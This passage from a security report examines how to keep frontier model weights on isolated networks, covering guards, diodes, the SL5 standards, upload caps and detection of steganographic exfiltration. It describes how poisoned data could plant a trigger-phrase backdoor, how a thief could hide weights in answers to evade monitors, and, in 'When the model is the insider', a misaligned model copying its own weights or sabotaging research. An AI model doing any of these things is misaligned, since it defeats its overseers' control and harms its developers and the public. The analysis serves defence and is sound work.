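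Stanton was speaking about military networks in general, but the point about chains raises a problem for how officials approve guards. They let a unit leave the less serious laboratory findings unfixed for a time, which is sensible if each flaw is harmless by itself. But if an attacker can combine three of them to take over a filter, the officials have accepted more risk than they intended.

Layers of filters also lose some of their value. In the earlier example, two independent picture filters each missed one malicious picture in 100, so both missed the same picture once in 10,000. Suppose AI makes attackers ten times as successful against each filter. Each now misses one picture in ten, and both miss the same one once in

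10 × 10 = 100.

Each filter's failure rate has risen tenfold, and the pair's has risen a hundredfold. Two filters are still better than one, but they add less protection than the designer expected.

Guards are slower to patch than ordinary computers because reviewers have to approve changes in advance. Let *λ* be the number of serious flaws that become public each year in a guard's software, and let *W* be the time in years from publication to an approved patch. The average number of known, unpatched flaws at any moment is *λW*. If flaws appear at random times, the share of the year with at least one of them open is

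1 − e^(−*λW*).

With one flaw a year and a 60-day approval process, at least one known flaw is open 15% of the time. With ten flaws a year, that rises to 81%, and the owner would have to cut approval to six days to return to 15%. These numbers are only an illustration. A guard may use little of the software in which people are finding flaws, and a tenfold rise across all software need not mean a tenfold rise in any one product.

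Faster patching can also disrupt networks. In November 2026, outages on the NSA's internal classified network led the agency to stagger staff arrivals and close its headquarters to most employees for an evening. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported that there was no immediate sign of a cyberattack and that the outages were possibly linked to a series of software upgrades. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the maintenance.

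The outage was not a breach, and a source told Matishak that classified national security work continued. But it shows that an isolated network can depend on the same software as the public internet and need the same patches. More flaws mean more patches that have to cross the boundary. Patches are large, complex files that contain programs, so they are among the hardest imports to inspect.

An attacker can't use software flaws, even new ones, to reverse a data diode's one-way link, because no program runs in the optical fibre and the light sensor at the receiving end can't transmit. The proxies on either side are ordinary software and still need patches.

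AI may also help defend guards. A manufacturer can use it to search for flaws before delivery, when fixing them is cheapest. The search should work best on small programs, which may eventually have no serious bugs left. Pydiode, for example, is a much better candidate than lidi, which relies on far more third-party code. In large filters that handle dozens of file formats, attackers and defenders will both keep finding flaws for some time, and defenders must also get each fix approved.

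### Why so few guard failures are public

Many of the publicly known breaches involved USB sticks, and none is a confirmed defeat of an accredited guard on a classified network. Attackers may go around guards partly because they are hard to defeat. But these breaches became public for reasons that would seldom apply to the defeat of a guard, so such a defeat could have gone unreported.

Stuxnet spread to computers outside its target, where antivirus companies could study it. Manning and Snowden took documents in order to make them public. The 2008 infection stayed largely out of official statements until Lynn described it two years later, which he told Shachtman he did to highlight the policy changes that followed. If a foreign agency quietly got secrets through a guard, the victim might not know, and neither side would have much reason to announce it.

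A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose the owner detects half of all guard failures, and one in ten of those becomes public. The chance that any given failure becomes public is then 5%. If there have been *k* failures, and each becomes public or stays secret independently of the others, the chance that the public hears of none is

0.95^*k*.

With 14 failures, the chance of complete silence is still 49%. It would take at least 59 failures to bring that chance below 5%. Both assumptions are guesses, but the owner's real detection rate could easily be lower, especially for failures of the rules.

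Intellipedia's *Air gapped network threats*, a leaked page from the US intelligence agencies' internal encyclopaedia, lists cross-domain solutions among the remote threats to air-gapped networks, alongside virtual private networks. This suggests that people with access to the secret cases did not consider the risk negligible, but it is not evidence that anyone has breached a network this way.

Governments could reduce the uncertainty without helping attackers by publishing totals, such as the number of serious failures across all guards in a year. A buyer outside government has to rely on the design, the certificates and whatever the manufacturer will disclose. This matters less for a diode, because the buyer can open the cabinet and trace the fibre, whereas a guard may pass the right files for years without its owner learning whether it has also passed a wrong one.

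## Designs for keeping frontier model weights on isolated networks

Current proposals for isolating model weights aim at Security Level 5 (SL5), one of five levels that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* for companies developing the most capable AI models. Each level lists the protections needed to stop a particular class of attacker. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most of them. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

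### What RAND asks of outside connections

RAND gives developers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a "completely isolated network", where RAND expects them to train models and do any research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by all routes combined, including disks. Each disk that leaves may hold at most 1% of the size of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model.

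The other is a sealed device modelled on the hardware security module, which stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. RAND's version would store the model's weights, run the model and allow some further training, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND expects all service to customers to come from such devices and thinks they would be far more robust than its other options. It knew of no existing example, so selling access to a model at SL5 would require developing one first.

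RAND allows external connections to the isolated network only for "production-critical uses" and wants all other work done in person. A network with any such connection is not strictly air-gapped.

An SL5 developer must also meet the requirements of the four lower levels. SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, such as a low-bandwidth cable. All traffic must also pass through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary programs, much like the hardware guard that Cliche and colleagues built. At this level, RAND suggests data diodes for the narrower job of carrying monitoring logs to a separate network where an intruder can't edit them.

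RAND's experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

### Three ways to connect the weights

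A developer can isolate its weights by having no network link, by using a diode that only lets data in, or by using a two-way link with guards and an outbound cap. An outbound cap is a fixed limit on how much data can leave the network in a given time. Ideally, hardware sets the limit, so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it.

With no link to outside networks, researchers can still train and study models, but only from computers inside the isolated network. Staff bring in patches and data on disks. Customers can't use the model remotely, though the developer could deliver a copy to a customer with a secure site of its own.

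An inward diode lets patches and training data enter the network without anyone carrying in a disk. Customers' questions could come in the same way, but the answers could not get out. Researchers also could not send results to colleagues outside the network.

With a two-way link, questions and patches come in through one guard, answers go out through another, and a cap limits the total amount of data that leaves. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the answers. RAND describes a small version for individual researchers at SL3, in which a server accepts code and data through an input-only connection and returns at most 400 kilobytes of results an hour. That is about 65,000 words of plain text, which is plenty for reading results but very little for copying a model. However, the link gives an intruder a permanent way to send out small secrets, such as encryption keys.

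| Design | Internal research | Software updates | Service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network link | Yes, for people inside the network | Staff carry them in | Only by delivering a copy of the model |
| Inward diode | Yes, with fresh data, but results cannot leave through the link | Through the diode, after screening | Not over the link, because answers cannot leave |
| Two-way link with guards and an outbound cap | Yes, including for researchers outside | Through the inward guard | Yes, if the answers fit under the cap |

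### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It had about 40 members when its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that it aimed to give US AI labs the option of SL5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is version 0.1 of the group's requirements. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, so that a lab that has prepared can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

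The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. The draft also covers protected models' inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. These can be much smaller than the weights, and an outbound cap that holds back terabytes of weights does not protect a secret that fits on a few pages. RAND points out that an engineer could even memorize a model's architecture, its structure before training, and leave the building with it.

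This helps explain why the draft has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where a company's staff and AI systems develop models and use them internally. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit any connection between this network and an external one. The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the protected weights and the systems that use them directly. The draft's limited two-way link connects an enclave to the wider SL5 Network, so it doesn't lead to the internet.

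| Boundary | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Outside world and SL5 Network | No network connection. Incoming data must pass through a separate staging area |
| One SL5 site and another | An encrypted link, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series |
| Wider SL5 Network and a Weight Enclave | A link for code and requests, with a hardware limit on what leaves the enclave |
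| One Weight Enclave and another | No direct network link. Transfers too large for the outbound limit go on encrypted media that people carry |

The SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components* describes the enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks" but also provides for code deployment and requests to the model across their boundary. Strictly speaking, only the outer network could have an air gap.

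Because external connections are banned, a company cannot serve the public from the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction because they have in mind a lab close to automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that still needed the sales would have to offer customers a less sensitive model, or keep a copy of the protected one somewhere less secure.

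### How work gets done around a Weight Enclave

Suppose a researcher in the wider SL5 Network wants a protected model to plan an experiment. Under the draft, this could work as follows:

1. The researcher sends a request across the boundary into the enclave.
2. The model runs on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation. They accept only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed.
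3. Software in the enclave removes the model's intermediate reasoning and anything else the researcher doesn't need, which saves outbound capacity.
4. The plan leaves through the hardware limit, while other systems look for hidden data and unusual traffic.
5. A less capable model in the wider network turns the plan into code, which runs in a confined environment outside the enclave.

The hardware limit is there in case everything else fails. Even if an intruder hides data from every monitor, the limit still caps how much can leave in a day. Thiergart and colleagues say this works only if the weights are substantially larger than the outputs the company needs. Otherwise, the company would have to find other controls. They do not require a diode or an accredited guard at this boundary, although a guard does much of the monitoring they ask for.

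Researchers are likely to dislike the code rules, which bar anyone from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires direct access to the weights, so researchers in that field would have to submit each new program for testing and signing before running it. The rules are looser in the wider network, where AI-written experiments can run without a full human review.

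Signing each program is also not enough by itself. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but lets anyone who can run it repeatedly extract the entire model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest either making the chip's built-in software accept operations only in an approved order, or combining operations into larger blocks that the company has checked as a whole.

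Existing chips do not meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial security claims for such chips usually do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers have to build these features into the silicon, so an AI company needs to ask for them years before it buys the chips.

#### Moving more than the link allows

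Each enclave has to fit within one building or site, which complicates training a model across several data centres. During training, the sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training calculates for the weights, and these can be too large for the outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example in which the sites synchronise once a day by couriering the gradients on encrypted disks. The training method would have to tolerate the long gaps between deliveries. The researchers concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

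Most of the secrets known to have left isolated networks also left on carried media. Encryption helps because a thief who takes only the disk can't read it without the key. The draft also requires two people, at least one with the company's highest internal clearance, to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, but it doesn't limit the capacity of a disk. RAND limits disk capacity and lets the full weights leave an isolated network only inside one of its sealed devices. RAND's rule is safer against an insider who can get both the disk and the key, but it depends on a device that RAND had never seen working.

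The draft also tries to block routes that involve no network or disk. Accelerators that process protected weights must sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could send messages by varying its computer's electromagnetic emissions. ESET found no use of such signals in the real air-gap attacks it reviewed, but an attacker with a $1 billion budget may have better methods.

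The web edition was last updated on 4 June 2026, according to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is still version 0.1, and the network rules in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* are the same as in March.

### Screening everything that comes in

An AI company constantly needs outside data, such as software updates and training text. Thiergart and colleagues require all of it to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors then check it for malicious content, and anything that fails stays in quarantine while the rest can go in.

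"Malicious" has a wider meaning here than in an ordinary import guard. It includes jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions) and poisoned training data. An attacker might publish thousands of poisoned web pages, hoping that a company will train on them. The trained model could then behave normally except when its input contains a particular phrase, which would cause it to write insecure code.

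The methods that guards use against dangerous files do little against poisoned text. A guard can rebuild a document and drop its macros, but the poisoned text carries over into the clean file. A format rule doesn't catch it either, because the text is valid. The detector has to predict what the data will do to a model, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

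Human reviewers can check only a tiny part of the data. RAND cites a rumour that OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model on more than 10 terabytes. At six bytes a word and 250 words a minute, one person would need

10¹³ ÷ (6 × 250) ≈ 6.7 billion minutes,

or more than 12,000 years without a break. The draft therefore requires human review only when a detector flags something, fails, or can't decide. Even then, the company may review just a sample of the quarantined data. A poisoned page that the detectors rate as harmless goes straight through.

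Companies must also record which version of a detector checked each piece of data, so that they can recheck it when detection improves. This is sensible, but the recheck may come too late, because deleting a file does not remove its effect from the weights of a model already trained on it.

The draft does not specify how approved data moves from the staging area into the SL5 Network. An inward diode would be an obvious choice, but if the staging computers are on the internet, it would arguably break the ban on external connections, even though nothing could leave through it. Disks would comply with the ban but bring back the problems of carrying data by hand. A later version could settle this by stating whether a one-way import link counts as a connection.

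### What the draft leaves undecided

The draft's most important omission is a figure for the outbound limit. Companies are supposed to set the limit low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, but the draft doesn't specify how long that is. The right limit depends partly on the size of the model, but without a minimum standard, two companies could both say they followed the draft while one allowed a hundred times as much data out as the other. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the June edition, still leaves the threshold undecided, along with whether anyone can reliably detect hostile data and how to certify the detectors.

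The long-distance links between sites may also be vulnerable. Encrypting traffic with two devices in series should protect it even if one device has a flaw, as with two independent filters in a guard. But the Task Force does not know whether even several devices would withstand a state attacker.

#### Who certifies the site

The draft takes many of its building rules from the US intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site. Nobody outside the company has to approve it, even though stolen weights could harm outsiders. The US military, by contrast, requires outside approval for a link that could endanger other people's networks. The accrediting officer's employer would also lose time and money if the site failed accreditation.

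The Task Force asks whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation. RAND wants protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence but says government accreditation is unnecessary. However, its security levels require skilled outside teams to attack the system, with access to its design and code. These tests would give the security officer better evidence, but the company would still decide how much risk to accept.

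The Task Force is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can check public records and interview references, but it has no access to what intelligence agencies know about foreign spies.

#### When the model is the insider

Some researchers worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might try to copy its own weights outside the network or sabotage the research it is helping with. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* treats this as a distinct form of insider threat, but neither the March draft nor the June edition has measures specific to it. The Task Force argues that the defences against states largely cover it.

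This is a reasonable argument for theft of the weights. Hardware limits, signed code and the lack of an internet connection apply equally to a spy and to the model. The argument is much weaker for sabotage. The model's answers are supposed to leave the enclave, so a subtly wrong experimental plan would pass under any limit. The company would then run the resulting code in the wider network, where the rules are looser. Vetting and two-person rules were made for humans, and would help only if the people who approved the model's work could recognise that something was wrong with it.

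### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, has put a commercial AI model on an isolated government network. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory.

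Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), in a passage that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, reports that an OpenAI representative delivered the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases with armed security in May 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, but its announcement does not mention the briefcases.

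The couriers may not have had to cross an air gap. On 8 May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* described the computer as moving to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August, after the delivery. If Vox is right, the laboratory may still have had an ordinary connection to Venado in May, and the briefcases would have served mainly to protect the weights from theft in transit.

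The installation shows that a capable model can be useful without a connection to its developer. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories share Venado for projects that include studying how plutonium ages. Grider, a laboratory official, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people became dependent on the model surprisingly fast. But these users have access to the classified network, so the laboratory can serve them without a link to the public. The laboratory also received a finished model, whereas training a new one would have required bringing in far more data, and more often.

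### Keeping a government's data in and keeping thieves out

The classified network at Los Alamos protects the laboratory's data from outsiders, including OpenAI. If a scientist asks o3 about a weapon design, the question and the answer should stay on a network that the company cannot reach. By contrast, an AI developer that isolates its own systems mainly aims to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

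If a badly configured guard let one megabyte of text a day leak from the laboratory's network, the result could be a disaster for the government. The leak would hardly matter for the weights, since a terabyte would take more than 2,700 years to leak at that rate. If a technician stole a disk that held only the unencrypted weights, the theft would expose OpenAI's model but none of the laboratory's nuclear secrets.

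Isolating one copy of a model's weights also does not protect the other copies. OpenAI offered o3 to ordinary customers over the internet as well, so a thief could target the weights outside the nuclear weapons laboratory. RAND warns that weights are still vulnerable if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, however good the rest of the security is. Hosting a model on a classified network therefore does not show that its developer protects the weights at SL5.

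Developers have taken part in planning for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The Task Force aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

Some preparations could start sooner and cost little. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes laying extra network cables before anyone needs them and, with employees' consent, recording which websites they use. The company could use these records to see what its staff would lose if it cut the internet connection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

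## Whether limited links can keep the weights in

A developer that serves a model over a network has to leave an outgoing link open, but it can try to limit how much data the link carries so that the weights can't get out. Ryan Greenblatt worked out this idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Spies usually want small files, such as emails or source code, which can leave a network in minutes. Model weights are so large that an upload limit might protect them even from an attacker who had taken over the servers that run the model.

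For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The weights are far larger than the outputs that have to leave.
2. Hardware can cap the outgoing volume even if an attacker controls every server.
3. The weights have no other way out.
4. A theft slow enough to fit under the cap comes too late to matter, or someone notices it first.
5. Useful work can continue under the restrictions.

### How long a theft would take

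Let *S* be the size of the weights and *C* the most data that can leave in a day. The thief compresses the weights by a factor of *k* and gets hold of a share *f* of the outgoing channel. The number of days the theft takes is then

*T* = *S* / (*k f C*).

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the thief can shrink them to a quarter of that size, so *k* = 4 and the thief has to get 250 gigabytes out.

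| Daily cap | Share of the channel the thief gets | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | All of it | 2.5 days |
| 100 GB | A tenth | 25 days |
| 1 GB | All of it | 250 days |
| 1 GB | A tenth | 2,500 days, or nearly 7 years |

A thief who uses the channel's full capacity leaves no room for customers' answers, so the developer would soon notice. The full-capacity figures show how much time staff would have to stop a thief who doesn't try to hide. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to use a smaller share of the capacity.

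Developers already compress models up to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves might compress them 16 to 100 times, because they can accept the extra work of repairing the damage afterwards. If thieves used all of a 1 GB cap, that would cut the 250 days to between 10 and 63. The upper end of the compression range is uncertain. The researchers tested only two small models after compression, and the larger one lost nearly a third of its score on a general knowledge test at about tenfold compression, though they also spent much less on repairing it.

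Larger weights help the defender because they take longer to steal. Anthropic described its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026, and stealing a 4-terabyte model would take four times as long as the table shows.

### When the answers add up to a whole model

A single answer is tiny compared with the weights, but the link has to carry the answers to every customer. Roy Rinberg, a computer scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors estimated in 2026 that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is about the same size. If the cap let all that text through, a thief who could use the whole channel could take an uncompressed model in about a day. Rinberg and his co-authors guessed how far to scale up a smaller service's traffic, so their estimate could be several times too high or too low.

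Greenblatt had hoped for a better ratio of output to weights. He expected the total output of a company's best model, over its whole life, to be at most a few factors of ten larger than the weights. He reasoned from a common rule for efficient training, under which a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each learned number in it. If customers were going to generate vastly more text than that, it would make sense to spend more on training a better model. As an extreme case, he imagined a future 100-terabyte model writing a short book for everyone on Earth. The books would total 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which at an optimistic tenth of a bit each would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model.

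Rinberg's figure covers all of a provider's models, including cheap ones whose theft would matter less, so it doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument about the best model. It does show that a cap high enough to let out all of a large provider's text would be nearly useless unless that text took up much less data.

#### Compressing the text

Greenblatt's answer is to shrink each reply before it crosses the link, with the help of a weaker model that the developer would not mind losing:

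1. An outer data centre, which holds only the weaker model, receives the customer's question and passes it to an inner data centre.
2. The strong model in the inner centre writes the answer.
3. The inner centre runs its own copy of the weaker model to predict each token of the answer, and sends out only the information needed to correct the predictions.
4. The outer centre makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and sends the full answer to the customer.

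If the weaker model gives a token a probability of *p*, sending that token takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A token it considers 90% likely takes 0.15 bits, and one it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance takes 10. Uncompressed text takes about 16 bits per token. In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, answers took less than 1 bit per token, but he thought reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures.

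Rinberg and his co-authors later tested several methods. The first two in the table below reproduce the answer exactly. In the third, the strong model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible before compression. In the last, the weaker model attempts the problem, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions and revises its attempt, so the strong model only has to send ten bits. The last two columns apply each result to a provider that outputs a terabyte of text a day and a thief who can use the whole channel and compress the weights fourfold.

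| Method | Compressed size | 1 TB a day becomes | Time to steal a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1,000 GB | 6 hours |
| General 7-billion-parameter model | 18% | 180 GB | 1.4 days |
| Same model with additions for each topic | 9% | 90 GB | 2.8 days |
| Brief rewriting, on maths and coding problems | 3% | 30 GB | 8.3 days |
| Ten yes-or-no questions | 0.06% to 0.4% when it works | 0.6 to 4 GB | 2 to 14 months |

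With exact compression, a provider of this size could therefore work within a cap of about 100 GB a day. A cap of 1 GB would depend on the yes-or-no questions, which customers who pay for the strong model would not accept because the questions closed only 7% to 72% of the gap between the two models, depending on the test.

#### Pictures, speech and separate sites

Text is also the easiest output to cap. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day. Adding one picture a day multiplies the data per user by about 50, and adding half an hour of speech multiplies it by about 1,000. They suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce sound and images, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

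A provider can also spread its traffic over several data centres and cap the outbound data from each. With ten sites, each would need 100 GB a day instead of a terabyte. This slows an attacker who gets into only one site, but an attacker inside all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the whole model as quickly as before.

### Enforcing the cap in hardware

A slow cable, which RAND also suggests, would keep the cap in place even if an attacker controlled every server. A cap of 100 GB a day works out at

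8 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 9.3 million bits per second,

so an old 10-megabit Ethernet link would almost enforce it unaided. For 1 GB a day, the link would run at 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of a dial-up modem.

Greenblatt also wants several independent devices to count the outgoing data. Optical splitters would give each device its own copy of the signal, and the devices would come from different manufacturing processes in case one had a hidden back door. They could show their totals on an attached screen, so they would need no network connection. Incoming traffic could use separate cables that can physically carry data only one way. Greenblatt did not know how easy those would be to build, but the $70 diode described earlier suggests the basic hardware is not hard to build.

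Uneven demand makes a slow cable less effective. Suppose customers need 100 GB a day on average but three times that rate at the busiest moment. A cable fast enough for that moment can carry 300 GB a day, and the spare 200 GB a day would let the thief send out the 250 GB of compressed weights in 30 hours. A device that allowed short bursts but cut the link when the day's total reached a limit would remove most of the spare capacity, though it would be more complicated than a slow cable and need careful testing.

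In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a version of upload limits, which it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls." It expected to tighten them until a thief who had compromised much of the company's network would still struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic said that the work had already forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other attacks. In the full report on its new protections, it added that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks and that the limits were a step in that direction.

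The limits were still in place in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This closes unneeded connections, but the approved ones still need a cap.

Anthropic describes its limits as network-level restrictions and gives no figure for them. Outsiders therefore can't put its value of *C* into the formula, or tell whether an attacker who controlled the network could raise it. In February, Anthropic said its current protections were not meant to handle state attackers with novel methods, or insiders who could get access to systems that process the weights.

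### Other ways out

Limiting how much data can leave over a network link does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and insiders have taken secrets out of isolated networks on portable media before. Greenblatt adds that thieves could drill through a wall or hide a small robot in the building during construction.

He proposes a data centre with thick walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance. Guards would search everyone who left, and staff would work inside in groups of five who watched one another. Physical theft would still be possible, but it needs people on site who might be caught, whereas a remote attacker can try repeatedly from another country at little personal risk. A cap that leaves physical theft as the only option therefore removes most of the potential attackers.

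Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could achieve this fairly cheaply, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He says he is not a security expert, and he made these estimates before the growth in traffic that Rinberg's figure reflects.

A developer that rents its servers can't build such a site on its own. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's safety policy, points out that a developer's weights are no more secure than the systems of the companies that provide its computers. This is true whether or not the post is right about Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic was offering its best public model directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If only one of them strictly capped outbound data, a thief could still target the others.

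The developer could require the same cap from every host, but it would still have to trust the host's staff and inspectors. For its most sensitive model, it could instead use only buildings it controls, but it would lose the extra capacity that the clouds provide.

### Whether anyone notices a slow theft

A cap gives defenders time, which only helps if they are likely to notice something. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then

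(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p* is 1%, a 25-day theft succeeds 78% of the time and a 250-day theft only 8%. But Brown and colleagues assume that a careful thief could keep *p* down to 0.1%, in which case even the 250-day theft succeeds 78% of the time. Improving detection enough to raise *p* tenfold therefore has nearly the same effect as tightening the cap enough to make the theft take ten times as long.

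Monitoring the volume of traffic, as New Zealand advises for diodes, would catch a thief who added data to the normal flow, but not one who hid the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. Hiding a message in something that looks innocent is called steganography. A model often has several natural choices for the next word, so malicious software could encode data in those choices while the volume stayed the same and the answers read normally. Accomplices posing as customers could then collect the answers.

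#### Checking answers by running them again

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a way to detect this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the same question and seed, honest software should choose almost exactly the same tokens again. Their system works as follows:

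1. The server that deals with customers logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server, with trusted software and its own copy of the model, checks a random sample of the answers. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is cheaper than writing a new one.
3. Security staff investigate differences that are too large to be accidental.

Some differences have an innocent cause. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token is chosen. In the researchers' tests, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. A thief can hide data in that variation, so the system limits the leak but does not stop it.

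Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers by counting the different tokens the verifier would accept at each point. A thief choosing among *n* acceptable tokens can convey at most log₂ *n* bits at that point, whatever the method of concealment. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

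That figure assumes that the thief can't compress the weights. With fourfold compression, it falls to about 50 days. Compressing the customers' text as well does not speed up the theft further, although the formula might suggest that the two gains multiply. If a terabyte of text can hide 5 GB, lossless compression may shrink the text to 90 GB, but it preserves every word and therefore everything hidden in the choice of words, so the thief still gets 5 GB a day.

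The system also depends on an uncompromised verification server, unaltered logs and a sample that the attacker can't predict. Rinberg and colleagues say the system cannot be a complete defence by itself. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, so it needs at least as much protection as the servers it checks, and the researchers suggest keeping it largely air-gapped. An inward diode would suit it well, since the logs only have to go in and staff could read any alarms on a screen beside the machine.

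#### When to raise the alarm

The 2025 design checked individual tokens and left each company to decide how many suspicious ones should set off an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addressed this with a test that adds up weak evidence over many answers. The test keeps a score that starts at 1, can rise after an answer with an unusual mismatch and can fall after an ordinary one. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and its software stay similar to those used to calibrate the test, so a company would have to recalibrate it after changes.

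The researchers tried the test on four open models. When the simulated thief did not know the seeds, the test caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The 2025 token check, which they set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream of answers.

Thieves were much harder to catch when they knew the seeds. On one model, the test detected every attack that hid about 0.026 bits per token, but on another it detected none at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. The second model produced more innocent mismatches, which made those caused by the thief harder to detect. A developer may therefore improve detection by making its own software more consistent and keeping the seeds secret.

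If every answer carried hidden data at 0.030 bits per token, a provider that sent out a terabyte of text a day would leak about 1.9 GB a day. At that rate, a thief would have to tamper with all the provider's answers for about 130 days to get the 250 GB of compressed weights out, and the experiment does not show whether the test would fail to detect the tampering for that long.

#### What stolen weights are worth by then

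Rinberg and colleagues argue that if stealing a model takes months or years, it may no longer be valuable by the time the theft is complete. This is reasonable if the thief is a competitor who wants the best model on the market, but less reassuring if the danger comes from what the model can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so two years later, even if nobody would pay for it. The delay would then help mainly by giving governments and companies time to prepare.

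A developer can also make the stolen copy easier to trace. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in a model's weights that recorded when and where that copy was made. They could still read the mark after training the model further, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The mark would help investigators find the source of a leak but not recover the weights.

Greenblatt suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that do not change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of a small model. Restoring the whole model seemed much harder, so the technique may slow an attacker, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

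### Why internal use suits caps better than mass service

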